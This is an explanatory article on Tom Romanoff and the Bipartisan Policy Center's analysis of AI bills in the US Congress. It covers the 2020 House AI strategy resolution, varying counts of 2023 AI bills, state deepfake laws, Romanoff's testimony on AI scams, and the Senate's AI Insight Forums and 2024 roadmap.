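# Tom Romanoff's analysis of AI bills in the US Congress

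## Tom Romanoff, the Bipartisan Policy Center and how Congress makes law

Tom Romanoff is an American technology policy specialist who directed the Technology Project at the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a Washington think tank that looks for policies both Republicans and Democrats can support. He was director during the 118th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2023, when members of both parties took up artificial intelligence (AI) after the release of ChatGPT. He and his team counted and sorted the AI bills and judged which approaches had a chance of becoming law. They based these judgements on BPC's idea of what makes a good bill and on the procedure that stops most bills in Congress.

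Romanoff worked on government IT before he moved into AI policy. He holds a master's degree in public policy and management from Carnegie Mellon University, and early in his career he helped the United Nations Development Program modernise its global data system. According to his staff biography, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tom Romanoff*, he then worked for several years with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, on government-wide IT and cybersecurity policy. In *Modern Scams*, his written testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Romanoff (2023) listed that office among his "clients", along with the Food and Drug Administration and the General Services Administration. He had advised the agencies' chief information officers and led teams working on the Federal Data Strategy. TheBridge's *Tom Romanoff*, a profile in a directory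 of technology and policy people, lists his previous job as programme manager at the firm Northramp, so he seems to have worked for the agencies as an outside consultant.

By August 2022 Romanoff was signing articles as director of the Technology Project. The project's web page, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Technology*, covers competition law, cybersecurity, broadband and virtual reality as well as AI. In mid-2024 the page listed three colleagues under him: John Soroushian, Danielle Draper and Sabine Neschke.

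Romanoff has since left BPC for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM's *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025), a news release, announced the move on 15 January. The 119th Congress had convened earlier that month. BPC kept publishing about AI legislation, but its work on that Congress is his only if it carries his name.

### What BPC looks for in a bill

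Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole and Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell, all former Senate majority leaders, founded the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) in 2007. Its statement of purpose, *Democracy depends on bipartisanship*, describes how opponents can keep their partisan beliefs and bargain until they have a text that both can vote for. The aim is "durable, passable policy". A partner organisation, BPC Action, works to win over members of Congress.

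An organisation with that aim will first ask whether an AI bill has sponsors from both parties and whether a narrower version would lose fewer votes. The merits still count, but a well-designed bill that only one party likes is of little use to BPC because it probably won't pass.

The method also tends to favour milder measures. For example, a BPC paper on AI ethics recommended a federal data privacy law and money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary AI standards, to develop optional technical standards. EPIC's *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, listed these recommendations alongside EPIC's own. EPIC also wanted a privacy law, but it wanted baseline technical standards to be mandatory. Optional standards are much easier for both parties to accept,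 but counting likely votes cannot establish whether they would protect anyone.

BPC's funding is another reason for some care. BPC invites corporations, foundations and individuals to support specific projects, and in March 2024 it used funding from Google to launch a programme teaching legislators the basics of AI. Google had a large stake in what Congress decided, but its funding does not show that a donor influenced any analysis of a bill.

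### How a bill becomes law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The bill gets a number, beginning with H.R. in the House of Representatives and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills go no further. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and that the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the ones that get attention. The committee may hold a hearing with outside witnesses, but the more important step is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Many bills that get through markup never receive a floor vote.

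The two chambers differ sharply at that point. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes to the floor. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of the votes. They set special terms for other bills, which need only a simple majority, so a united majority party can pass them alone.

A simple majority usually cannot force a bill through the Senate, because opponents can hold it up indefinitely unless three-fifths of the senators, usually 60 of 100, vote to end debate. The Senate can skip this step by unanimous consent, but then a single objection stops the bill. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 seats in the 118th Congress, while Republicans held the House. A contested AI bill therefore needed the two-party support that BPC prefers, including at least nine Republican senators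 and the cooperation of the Republican House leadership.

Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the President must sign it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this rarely happens. A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, however far it got, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number. The number of bills on a subject is therefore a fair measure of how much members care about it but a poor guide to what they will enact.

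Congress has to enact some bills every year, above all the annual defence bill and the spending bills, and members try to attach their own measures to them instead of passing them separately. Senate amendments usually don't have to concern the subject of the bill they amend. The Congressional Record (2020), the official report of debates, has an example from 8 December 2020. Jenniffer González-Colón, Puerto Rico's non-voting representative in the House, spoke in support of the defence bill and pointed out that it would also create a day in honour of a Puerto Rican infantry regiment and reauthorise the Coast Guard. An AI measure can be attached to a larger bill in the same way, and anyone who follows only free-standing bills will miss it.

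A law that sets up a programme does not pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) distinguishes an authorization, which creates or continues a programme and permits later funding, from an appropriation, which provides the money. As Saturno and Lynch (2023) point out in *The Appropriations Process*, the Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress can authorize a large AI research programme one year and give it little or nothing the next.

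### The House resolution on a national AI strategy

BPC began working on AI before the rush of 2023, with two members of the House. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired a subcommittee on information technology, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its senior minority member. In 2018 they held a series of hearings on AI and published *Rise of the Machines*, a report warning that the United States could not keep its lead without political leadership from Congress and the executive branch.

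Romanoff told the Senate in 2023 that BPC's partnership with the pair dated from 2018. Contemporary sources suggest it began later. According to BPC's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*, Hurd made the project public in October 2019. In December 2020, he told the House that the work with BPC had taken "almost a year". The 2018 date better matches the hearings.

BPC brought together people from business, universities, civil society and government, and from those meetings produced four white papers, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. Bipartisan Policy Center's *National AI Strategy Resolution a Critical Step* presents the papers as the groundwork for a resolution that Hurd and Kelly introduced in September 2020. That first version was a concurrent resolution, which needs the agreement of both chambers, and it went to six House committees. Later that month Hurd said he and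 Kelly were "twisting arms" for more co-sponsors. FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020) reported his plan to turn the document's 80 or more recommendations into individual bills, each as narrow as possible because narrow bills pass more easily. He wanted existing committees and agencies to each handle their own part, rather than a new "Department of AI".

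On 4 December Hurd and Kelly tried again with House Resolution 1250, which needed only the House's approval. The Congressional Record lists nine sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, and referral to the same six committees. On 8 December Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take the resolution from the committees and consider it at once. Nobody objected, and the Record shows that the House adopted it without a recorded vote. Its easy passage is weak evidence of agreement on AI policy, because the resolution wasn't binding and members didn't have to record their votes.

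The U.S. House of Representatives set out five principles for a national AI strategy in *H. Res. 1250* (2020): global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and a combined principle of ethics, reduced bias, fairness and privacy. The resolution's more specific passages are closer to later debates. The House said that federal oversight of AI should start with a review of existing rules, and that regulators should consider how risky each application is. It wanted committees to look for gaps in the law and advance privacy reform. It favoured more research money, voluntary standards and limited market trials supervised by regulators, and it thought Congress should consider a national computing and data resource for researchers.

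None of this had legal force, because House Resolution 1250 is a simple resolution, a form in which one chamber states an opinion or arranges its own business. It never goes to the other chamber or to the President, and the Congressional Research Service notes that simple and concurrent resolutions "cannot make law". The wording shows how a resolution differs from a bill. Immediately before adopting the resolution, the House passed a bill on deepfakes, which are deceptive AI-made images, sound and video. Under that bill the director of the National Science Foundation "shall" support research on detecting manipulated content, whereas the resolution lists things the government "should" do. The resolution gave principles for a strategy that somebody else would have to write, although Romanoff later described it to the Senate as a strategy in itself.

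Publications that track legislation described the resolution inconsistently. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House*, a trade press report, called it a "bill" in the headline and a "non-binding resolution" in the text. LegiScan's *US HR1250* (2020), an entry on a bill-tracking site, lists its status as "died in chamber", although the history below shows that the House agreed to it. Counts of its contents also vary. MeriTalk found 78 actions, while Jason Grumet, then BPC's president, spoke of 50 recommendations and 20 principles from BPC's papers in a statement that Donnellan published as *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership*.

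BPC's role in the text is well documented. Hurd and Kelly both credited BPC on the House floor. *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals*, published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that co-wrote the national security paper, also traces the resolution to BPC's project. Romanoff's own role is less clear. Grumet made BPC's public statements at the time, and Romanoff was speaking for the organisation when he told senators that "we" helped pass the resolution.

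### The 2022 Ripon Forum article

The earliest source found for Romanoff's own view of what Congress could pass is a short article in the August 2022 issue of the *Ripon Forum*, the magazine of a centrist Republican group. In *Where Bipartisan Opportunities Exist for Tech Reform*, Romanoff (2022) began by describing a stalemate in which both parties were angry with the large technology companies and considered the industry vital to the country, but agreed on little about how to regulate it. Meanwhile, the European Union was writing the rules on data privacy, and Russia and China were using cyberattacks to reach sensitive information and influence political debates.

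Romanoff expected the November elections to deepen the partisan split. He thought Republicans would probably win the House, which they did, and would investigate what they saw as bias against conservative speech online, an effort few Democrats supported. Democrats cared more about competition and, without the House, would pursue it through federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, chaired by Lina Khan. He saw one possible opening on online bias and misinformation, a reform of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress could add exceptions to it or pass new laws alongside it, though he did not predict that it would.

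Romanoff then named three areas with "broad support". The first and hardest was a national data privacy law, which Congress had failed to pass in six sessions. He believed that the lack of one was at the root of the public backlash against technology companies, and that many other technology proposals would work better with a federal law in place. Without it, people's privacy increasingly depended on where they were, as China, the European Union and a growing number of US states made their own rules, and companies faced the cost of complying with all of them. He called the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the latest bipartisan bill, "a new starting place". It expired with that Congress a few months later without a floor vote in either chamber, so "broad support" in the article is best read as agreement on a goal rather than on a particular bill.

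His case for cybersecurity was stronger because Congress had already passed bipartisan laws to protect the country's digital infrastructure. He suggested that Congress continue with digital identification to fight online fraud, training for cybersecurity workers and protection of the digital supply chain. These measures spend money or build capacity and place few new duties on technology companies.

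The same is true of his last area, research funding. Romanoff argued for it from past returns, and his main example of a technology that began in a government laboratory was the internet. He warned that the country risked losing the materials, expertise and capacity to build the next generation of technology, and pointed to a Senate bill, the US Innovation and Competition Act, as an attempt to prevent that. Congress enacted the bill's successor, the CHIPS and Science Act, the same month, so this was the best supported of his three choices, but also the least daring forecast. Romanoff mentioned AI once in the article, in a list of fields that deserve research money, alongside quantum computing and 6G wireless networks, and did not propose regulating it.

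## The AI bills of 2023 and how they were counted and sorted

Before the November 2022 elections, Romanoff spoke at a BPC panel on what the 118th Congress might do about technology. The event page, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tech Policy on the Horizon*, lists the panel's focus as content moderation, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency and data privacy, not AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. By October 2023, congressional committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year, according to Inside Global Tech's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023), an article on the law firm Covington's blog.

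### BPC's briefing of October 2023

BPC presented its own count of the AI bills on 31 October 2023 to Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023) put the number introduced or reintroduced in that Congress at about 43, under the heading "Congress's Hurry Up and Wait Approach". The slides describe the Technology Project but name no speaker, so the count is BPC's rather than Romanoff's own.

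More than half of the bills dealt with risk assessment and transparency. BPC named no individual bills, but the AI Labeling Act of 2023 clearly fits. It would require generative AI systems to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure, according to *AI tracker both chambers*, a list of bills by the law firm Steptoe. Reuters' *US Congress to consider two new bills on AI* (2023) describes another example, a bipartisan Senate bill from June 2023 that would require the federal government to be open about using AI to interact with people.

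The next largest group of bills would require or restrict features of online platforms, or expose their operators to product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products. The *AI Legislation Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, includes the ASK Act, which concerns AI features offered to minors. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a liability bill that would remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. BPC also saw growing interest in banning all use of AI in certain areas.

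The bills that drew the most attention concerned elections, deepfakes and the ranking of online content. One of them, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban deceptive AI-made material about candidates for federal office. BPC found that the "vast majority" of the 43 bills were bipartisan and that most began in the Senate, though some divisions along party lines had emerged. It did not describe those divisions or predict which bills would pass.

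Some of the bipartisan bills imposed few requirements on anyone outside government. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced one to train federal officials in AI and another to make each agency appoint someone responsible for it, the National Law Review reported. The parties can agree on such bills more easily than on requirements for companies, so a high share of bipartisan bills does not show that they agreed on how to regulate the industry.

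### A licensing agency or a commission

A few members wanted something much broader. Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan in late summer 2023 under which AI companies would register with an agency that audits models and issues licences (Roll Call, *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, led the other bipartisan group of senators with a plan for comprehensive legislation. His group offered a set of aims and a new process for writing the laws, which became the AI Insight Forums (Covington, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2023).

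Licensing had met opposition even before the Blumenthal-Hawley plan appeared. After a Senate hearing on the idea in May, Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023) that regulators need to know the industry they oversee. What counts as harm differs between consumer finance and other industries, and she thought one agency for all AI made no more sense than one agency for all human decisions.

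Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, told Roll Call that the government should act early because AI advances faster than Congress makes policy, its next capabilities are hard to predict, and new models spread quickly. He said that if the government waits for concrete harm before regulating the most advanced systems, it will almost certainly be too late.

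These two arguments are partly about different things. Omaar's is strongest for particular uses of AI, such as lending, where a regulator with the right knowledge already exists. Scharre was concerned about the most capable general-purpose models, which could be dangerous before any one industry adopts them. Congress could leave lending to the financial regulators and require licences only for the most capable models. It would still have to create an agency with the power to refuse a licence, which is a much bigger step than the voluntary standards BPC had recommended in 2020.

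In the House, the National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) would have a bipartisan commission of experts design the rules. According to the New England Council's *AI Research Report* (2023), a business association's overview of pending bills, the commission's main goal is a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI. Members who disagree about the rules can still vote for a commission, but Congress would then have to wait for its report and pass another law. Scharre's point about speed therefore also counts against a commission.

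Anna Lenhart of George Washington University sorted the pending bills by approach in *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), published by the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics. She thought commissions and task forces could help the parties and agencies work together, but warned Congress not to ask understaffed agencies for work that was already under way or finished. She also observed that most such provisions pass as parts of larger packages. A commission therefore probably had its best chance as part of a must-pass bill.

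### Why the counts differ

The Bipartisan Policy Center's count of 43 may include the commission bill, but it cannot include the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan, which was then an outline without a bill number. The slides don't list the bills, so readers cannot use them to check the total. BPC's technology page also had no AI bill tracker in May 2024. Its latest posts covered small businesses, open and closed AI models, lawsuits over generative AI and a federal rule on AI in health care.

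Other organisations' lists show how much the count depends on the rule for including a bill. Eight days before BPC's briefing, Covington's lawyers wrote in Inside Global Tech of "more than 30 AI-focused bills". Few of the bills missing from Covington's count can have been introduced in those eight days, so the two organisations probably used different rules. In *AI Legislation*, the law firm Mintz tried to list only bills that mainly concern AI regulation or would create significant AI rules or programmes. Steptoe used a broader rule and included a large package on Black maternal health because the package would commission a report on technology that includes AI.

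Counts also differ because a compiler can count companion bills, the matching versions that members introduce in the House and Senate, once or twice. The AI Labeling Act, for example, is both S. 2691 and H.R. 6466. The House version appeared on 21 November 2023, after BPC's count, so BPC could have counted only the Senate one. BPC's count probably also came too early to include a bipartisan bill from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, that combined transparency for consumers with closer oversight of high-impact AI. Thune (2023) wrote on 1 December that he had "recently introduced" it.

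The categories vary between sources, as the totals do. American Action Forum puts the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a national resource to widen access to AI research, under "Enabling AI Use". Steptoe puts what is evidently the same bill under "Input Transparency", because the resource would offer curated data for training models. Steptoe also rates each bill's chances of advancing. It gave both this bill and the AI Labeling Act "possible movement", and rated a study of AI's environmental effects "not likely".

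*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, analysed 150 AI bills from the whole 118th Congress. The list came from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute whose researchers had hand-picked bills related or "adjacent" to AI. It includes an annual intelligence authorization bill, which covers far more than AI.

Much of the gap between 43 and 150 comes from the different lengths of time covered. BPC counted bills from the first ten months, about four a month, while the Harvard list covers two years, at about six a month. If both had used the same rule for what to count, members would have introduced the other 107 bills in the last 14 months, or nearly eight a month. Interest in AI grew, but the Brennan Center's broad rule may account for some of the apparent increase in the monthly rate.

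Comparisons with earlier years need similar caution. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) that AI was "barely on Washington's radar screen" a year before. Yet Carvão and colleagues cite a count of 75 bills in the previous Congress that centred on AI or had provisions about it. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, by Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), has the broadest scope of all. It covers 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025, including bills on automated decision systems, which need not use AI.

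BPC's claim that the "vast majority" of its 43 bills were bipartisan is hard to reconcile with the Harvard figures. Carvão and colleagues classed only 54 of 150 bills, or 36%, as bipartisan, and 72 as Democratic. If "vast majority" meant four-fifths, or about 34 bills, and the Harvard list includes all 43, then only 20 of the other 107 could have been bipartisan. A drop from 80% to 19% is hard to believe, so the two groups probably defined the word differently. A bill might count as bipartisan with just one co-sponsor from the other party, or only with something closer to an even split.

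The Harvard figure is more reliable because it is based on sponsorship records for a known list of bills. The difference matters particularly for BPC's method because, when an analyst looks first for bills with support from both parties, a loose definition of bipartisan support will make the field look much more promising than it is.

The Senate also seems to have lost its lead. The Harvard team found that the Senate Commerce Committee received 33 AI bills, nearly half of those sent to Senate committees. That implies roughly 70 Senate bills, slightly under half of the 150.

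BPC's ranking of subjects is better supported. The Harvard team used software that scores the words distinctive to each bill, then checked the resulting labels by hand and with a language model. "Responsible and ethical AI" was the main subject of 71 bills, compared with 24 for national security. That category differs from BPC's "risk assessment and transparency", but both suggest that members mostly wrote bills about how to build and use AI safely and fairly. Copyright was the main subject of only four bills, despite the public argument over it.

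### Deepfake bills in the states

BPC's briefing also covered state legislatures, where it called deepfakes the most popular theme and the one most likely to pass, citing six bills passed out of 37, or 16%. That rate is only slightly higher than the 15% it reported for AI bills in general, where 29 of about 190 had passed at least one chamber.

The two percentages measure different things. BPC's figures and some of its wording match BSA's *State AI Legislation Surges by 440% in 2023* (2023), a September news release from a software industry group. BSA reported that 16% of deepfake bills became law, but its 15% for all AI bills includes those that had passed only one chamber. Only 14 of the AI bills, or 7%, had become law.

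| State bills in 2023 | Introduced | Passed at least one chamber | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills | About 190 | 29 (15%) | 14 (7%) |
| Deepfake bills | 37 | Not given | 6 (16%) |

Deepfake bills were therefore more than twice as likely to become law as AI bills overall. The gap is wider when they are compared with only the other 153 or so bills, eight of which (about 5%) became law. BPC was right that deepfake bills did unusually well, though its slide compared the wrong figures. Deepfake bills may not have been the most likely to pass of any theme, because six laws are a small sample and BSA's release doesn't give success rates for other themes.

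The rates were also provisional, because many of the 2023 bills had another year to pass. Most states have two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a company that tracks state bills. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) reported that BSA's next count was 407 state AI bills by 7 February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier. Interest in deepfakes continued, with nearly half of the 407 bills addressing them. MultiState put the total for 2025 at 1,200 bills, and the growing number of state laws later drew Congress into a dispute over preemption.

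### Romanoff's testimony on AI scams

On 16 November 2023, Romanoff discussed deepfakes in his testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging about fraud against older people. The committee studies problems but cannot send bills to the floor.

He told the senators that generative AI makes fraud cheaper, faster and more convincing, and named five risks:

- deepfakes that mislead the public or impersonate people
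- fraudulent messages that copy a real person's way of writing
- fake documents and images for identity theft
- false news that moves financial markets
- automated versions of old frauds such as romance and lottery scams

Romanoff's evidence for the scale of AI fraud was mixed. He cited Federal Trade Commission figures showing that Americans' losses to online fraud rose from $3.5 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, but he warned against attributing the whole increase to AI. For voice cloning, he relied on McAfee, which sells security software. The company reported that less than three seconds of recorded speech is enough to make a convincing clone, and that one in four of the more than 7,000 people it surveyed had experienced a voice-cloning scam.

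Romanoff was doubtful about software that detects and labels deepfakes. He called current detectors unreliable, especially against an AI system trained to beat them, and expected an arms race between the two. Publicly available tools may add watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-made content, but programs built for fraud won't. A labelling law has the same problem. It can help people recognise content from companies that obey it, but it can't make unlabelled content trustworthy.

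Another difficulty was deciding what such a law should apply to. Romanoff asked whether "synthetic media" means any altered media, and how to tell AI-generated media from replicated media. A broad definition could cover ordinary photo editing, while one limited to AI would miss a misleading video made with conventional software.

He also raised Section 230, the liability shield for websites. It usually protects a platform that hosts a scammer's fake video, but not the scammer. It is less clear whether it protects a company whose own AI system generated the video, because the company may have helped create the content. Romanoff asked only about platforms that post such images, and called their protection an area for "consideration" without proposing a change.

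Romanoff noted that many House bills aimed to counter deepfakes and that several states were advancing their own, but he did not endorse any of them. He also described President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which directed the Commerce Department to work on tracing the origin of content and marking AI-generated material, but he did not say whether Congress should turn it into law.

Romanoff was more definite about what banks and other companies could do. He thought AI would be central to finding patterns in criminal activity, but warned that developers must deal with bias in the training data. Regulators had fined companies for using postcodes and similar details to discriminate in lending, and an AI system trained on such decisions would repeat the discrimination on a larger scale.

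He also recommended multi-factor authentication, in which customers prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. Some banks identified customers by voice, and criminals had used cloned voices to get past this check. Romanoff accepted voice and other biometric checks as part of a system but not as the only safeguard. Banks can adopt multi-factor authentication without a new law, and he did not ask the senators to require it.

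## The Senate's AI forums and its 2024 roadmap

When Romanoff testified about AI scams in November 2023, Chuck Schumer was two-thirds of the way through a series of closed meetings on AI. Schumer hoped the meetings would lead to comprehensive legislation, but they led instead to the May 2024 roadmap, a list of topics for Senate committees. In its response to the roadmap, BPC set out what it wanted from Congress.

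### Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer announced his plan on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS (2023) transcript, he put innovation first and argued that it would stall if people thought AI was unsafe. His other aims were security, accountability, foundations and explainability, which form the acronym SAFE. Schumer's one-page summary, *SAFE Innovation Framework*, defines security to include workers' jobs as well as national defence. Accountability covers misinformation, bias, copyright and liability, and foundations means democratic values, including the protection of elections.

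Schumer thought explainability might be the greatest challenge. He wanted to require companies to let users find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another, without giving away the companies' trade secrets. He admitted that even experts don't always know why an algorithm gives a particular answer.

Schumer also wanted a new way to prepare the laws. Senators at a hearing question witnesses for five minutes at a time, and he expected AI to have changed before Congress could learn enough that way. He proposed to seat experts who disagreed around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and develop the bills. Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico led the effort with him.

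### The nine AI Insight Forums

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three briefings for senators that summer, the last one classified, and then nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December. The first forum was a general discussion. The others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. The group counted more than 150 expert participants in all.

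Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first forum, along with civil rights and labour leaders. Fortune (2023) reported that all 100 senators could attend but the public could not. According to the Butler Eagle, Schumer said more than 60 senators came. Few seem to have kept attending. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) listed only two senators besides the hosts at any part of the eighth forum, on long-term risks, and five at the ninth, on national security.

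Miller also tracked who was invited to speak. Of the 127 participants in the first seven forums, 13 came from unions. The ninth had 21 participants, including representatives of two civil liberties groups and one union, and most of the others came from the technology and defence industries or had held senior posts in defence. At the forum on high-impact uses, the senators heard from the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that critics accused of training its system on people's faces without consent. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said this was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety".

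The senators held the meetings in private because they wanted experts to challenge each other frankly, with senators acting as moderators. Josh Hawley, who had his own plan for licensing AI companies, attacked the first one as "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Schumer's office published participants' written statements, including those in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer), but outsiders could not tell which arguments had persuaded the senators.

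Schumer asked for shows of hands to find points of agreement. Everyone at the first forum agreed that some legislation was necessary, and everyone at the second agreed that AI innovation needed significant federal funding, according to TIME. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government.

Participants agreed less on specific proposals. At the seventh forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill against unauthorised digital copies of performers. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger protection for free speech before it would back the bill. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each participant to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial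 interest in AI. Russell also rejected the question, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to "step in and say what they have an interest in".

### What the roadmap recommended

The four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. It makes recommendations and contains no draft law. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations, which the senators grouped into eight areas and addressed mainly to Senate committees.

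| Area | Examples of the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI; create a national computing and data resource for researchers |
| Workforce | Support retraining; measure the effects of automation; consider changes to high-skilled immigration |
| High-impact uses | Look for gaps in how existing law applies to AI; consider a ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour |
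| Elections | Promote watermarks and records of origin for AI-made election content |
| Privacy and liability | Pass a comprehensive privacy law; consider whether liability standards need to change |
| Transparency and copyright | Consider rules on disclosing the use of AI and the data used to train it |
| Safeguards against risk | Work out when developers should have to submit models for evaluation before release |
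| National security | Work out when a powerful AI system should be subject to export controls or classified |

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Congress had created the commission through a 2018 defence bill and that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Schmidt also took part in two of the forums. News reports disagreed about the amount. Fortune (2024) put it at $32 billion over three years, but the senators wrote "per year" and wanted to reach that level as soon as possible. After the second forum, Rounds had described a rise from $8 billion to $16 billion and then $32 billion, a total of $56 billion over three years.

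The senators asked the Appropriations Committee to use emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and the target. Ambrose (2024) explained in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* that some of the money would go to programmes that Congress had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act but not fully funded.

The senators gave an amount for spending and named agencies and bills. They were much less definite about duties for companies, where they mostly asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "review". For example, Schumer wanted in June 2023 to require companies to help users understand an AI system's answers. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues asked committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

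They left the legislation to committees because AI does not fit within any one committee's responsibilities. Will Hurd had similarly planned in 2020 to divide the House's AI strategy into narrow bills. Schumer had originally wanted a package. Klon Kitchen, a technology policy consultant, had warned in TIME in October 2023 that Congress would probably end up with "incremental, narrow fixes".

Separate bills are easier to pass, but they make it harder to bargain between different aims. In a package, a senator who wants research money may have to accept protections against discrimination to get it. If the two are in separate bills, Congress can fund the research and drop the protections. Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post election* (2024) reported that by November 2024 Congress was concentrating on research bills and had left bias and job losses for the following year.

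### BPC's response

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC)'s unsigned statement, *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, praised the senators for balancing AI's benefits against its risks and for consulting so many people, which BPC saw as protection against hasty policy. BPC objected to none of the recommendations but added several requests. Many concerned the government's own use of AI, and agencies could have started on some of them without Congress.

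The clearest case is tax administration, where BPC wanted guidelines on using AI to answer taxpayers' questions and to search large amounts of data for improper payments, with clear rules on data protection and training for staff. It expected AI to improve customer service and reduce the paperwork needed to prove eligibility for benefits. The Internal Revenue Service can write guidelines for its own staff, but training and new computer systems cost money.

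BPC also wanted "AI-ready data", meaning government data that AI systems can find and use, because it thought better access would encourage innovation. It wanted a shared system for the whole government, which the senators listed among the projects that needed new funding.

On recruitment, BPC welcomed the senators' plan to bring in AI specialists through the US Digital Service and two presidential fellowship programmes. It suggested lending skilled employees to agencies starting AI programmes, which the agencies could largely arrange themselves. It also wanted to expand the statistical agencies, whose staff already do research with large amounts of data, and to have AmeriCorps, the national service programme, work on AI literacy, both of which would need money.

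For workers outside government, BPC recommended apprenticeships, internships and new kinds of credentials because people's needs and circumstances differ. It wanted policymakers to check whether the social safety net would be adequate if AI disrupted jobs. BPC also asked for an immigration system that attracts and keeps AI specialists. Grants could pay for much of the training, but changing the immigration system would require a new law.

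BPC thought that NIST needed money rather than new powers, and that the roadmap could not work unless Congress funded the agency. The senators wanted to fund AI testing facilities, NIST's AI Safety Institute, and long-delayed work on the agency's buildings.

BPC's most distinctive request was to keep AI funding separate from general IT funding. Many federal computer systems need modernising to make them secure, and BPC wanted that work to remain a priority. If both came out of one budget, an agency could spend the money on a chatbot and put off replacing an insecure database. Congress can separate the funds in its spending bills without changing any other law. The two would be hard to separate in practice, because the senators proposed "updating IT infrastructure to utilize modern data science and AI technologies", which is both AI and general IT work.

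BPC came close to criticism only on the Energy Department. It urged Congress and the senators to "think more strategically" about the department, which had long experience of AI research and whose national laboratories ran the world's two fastest supercomputers. The department had just announced an AI initiative for science, energy and national security, and BPC thought a national strategy should build on such programmes, which depend on appropriations. BPC also wanted better measurements of data centres' energy use, so that the country could meet demand without holding back AI. The Energy Information Administration could start by adding data centres to its voluntary surveys, as the senators had suggested.

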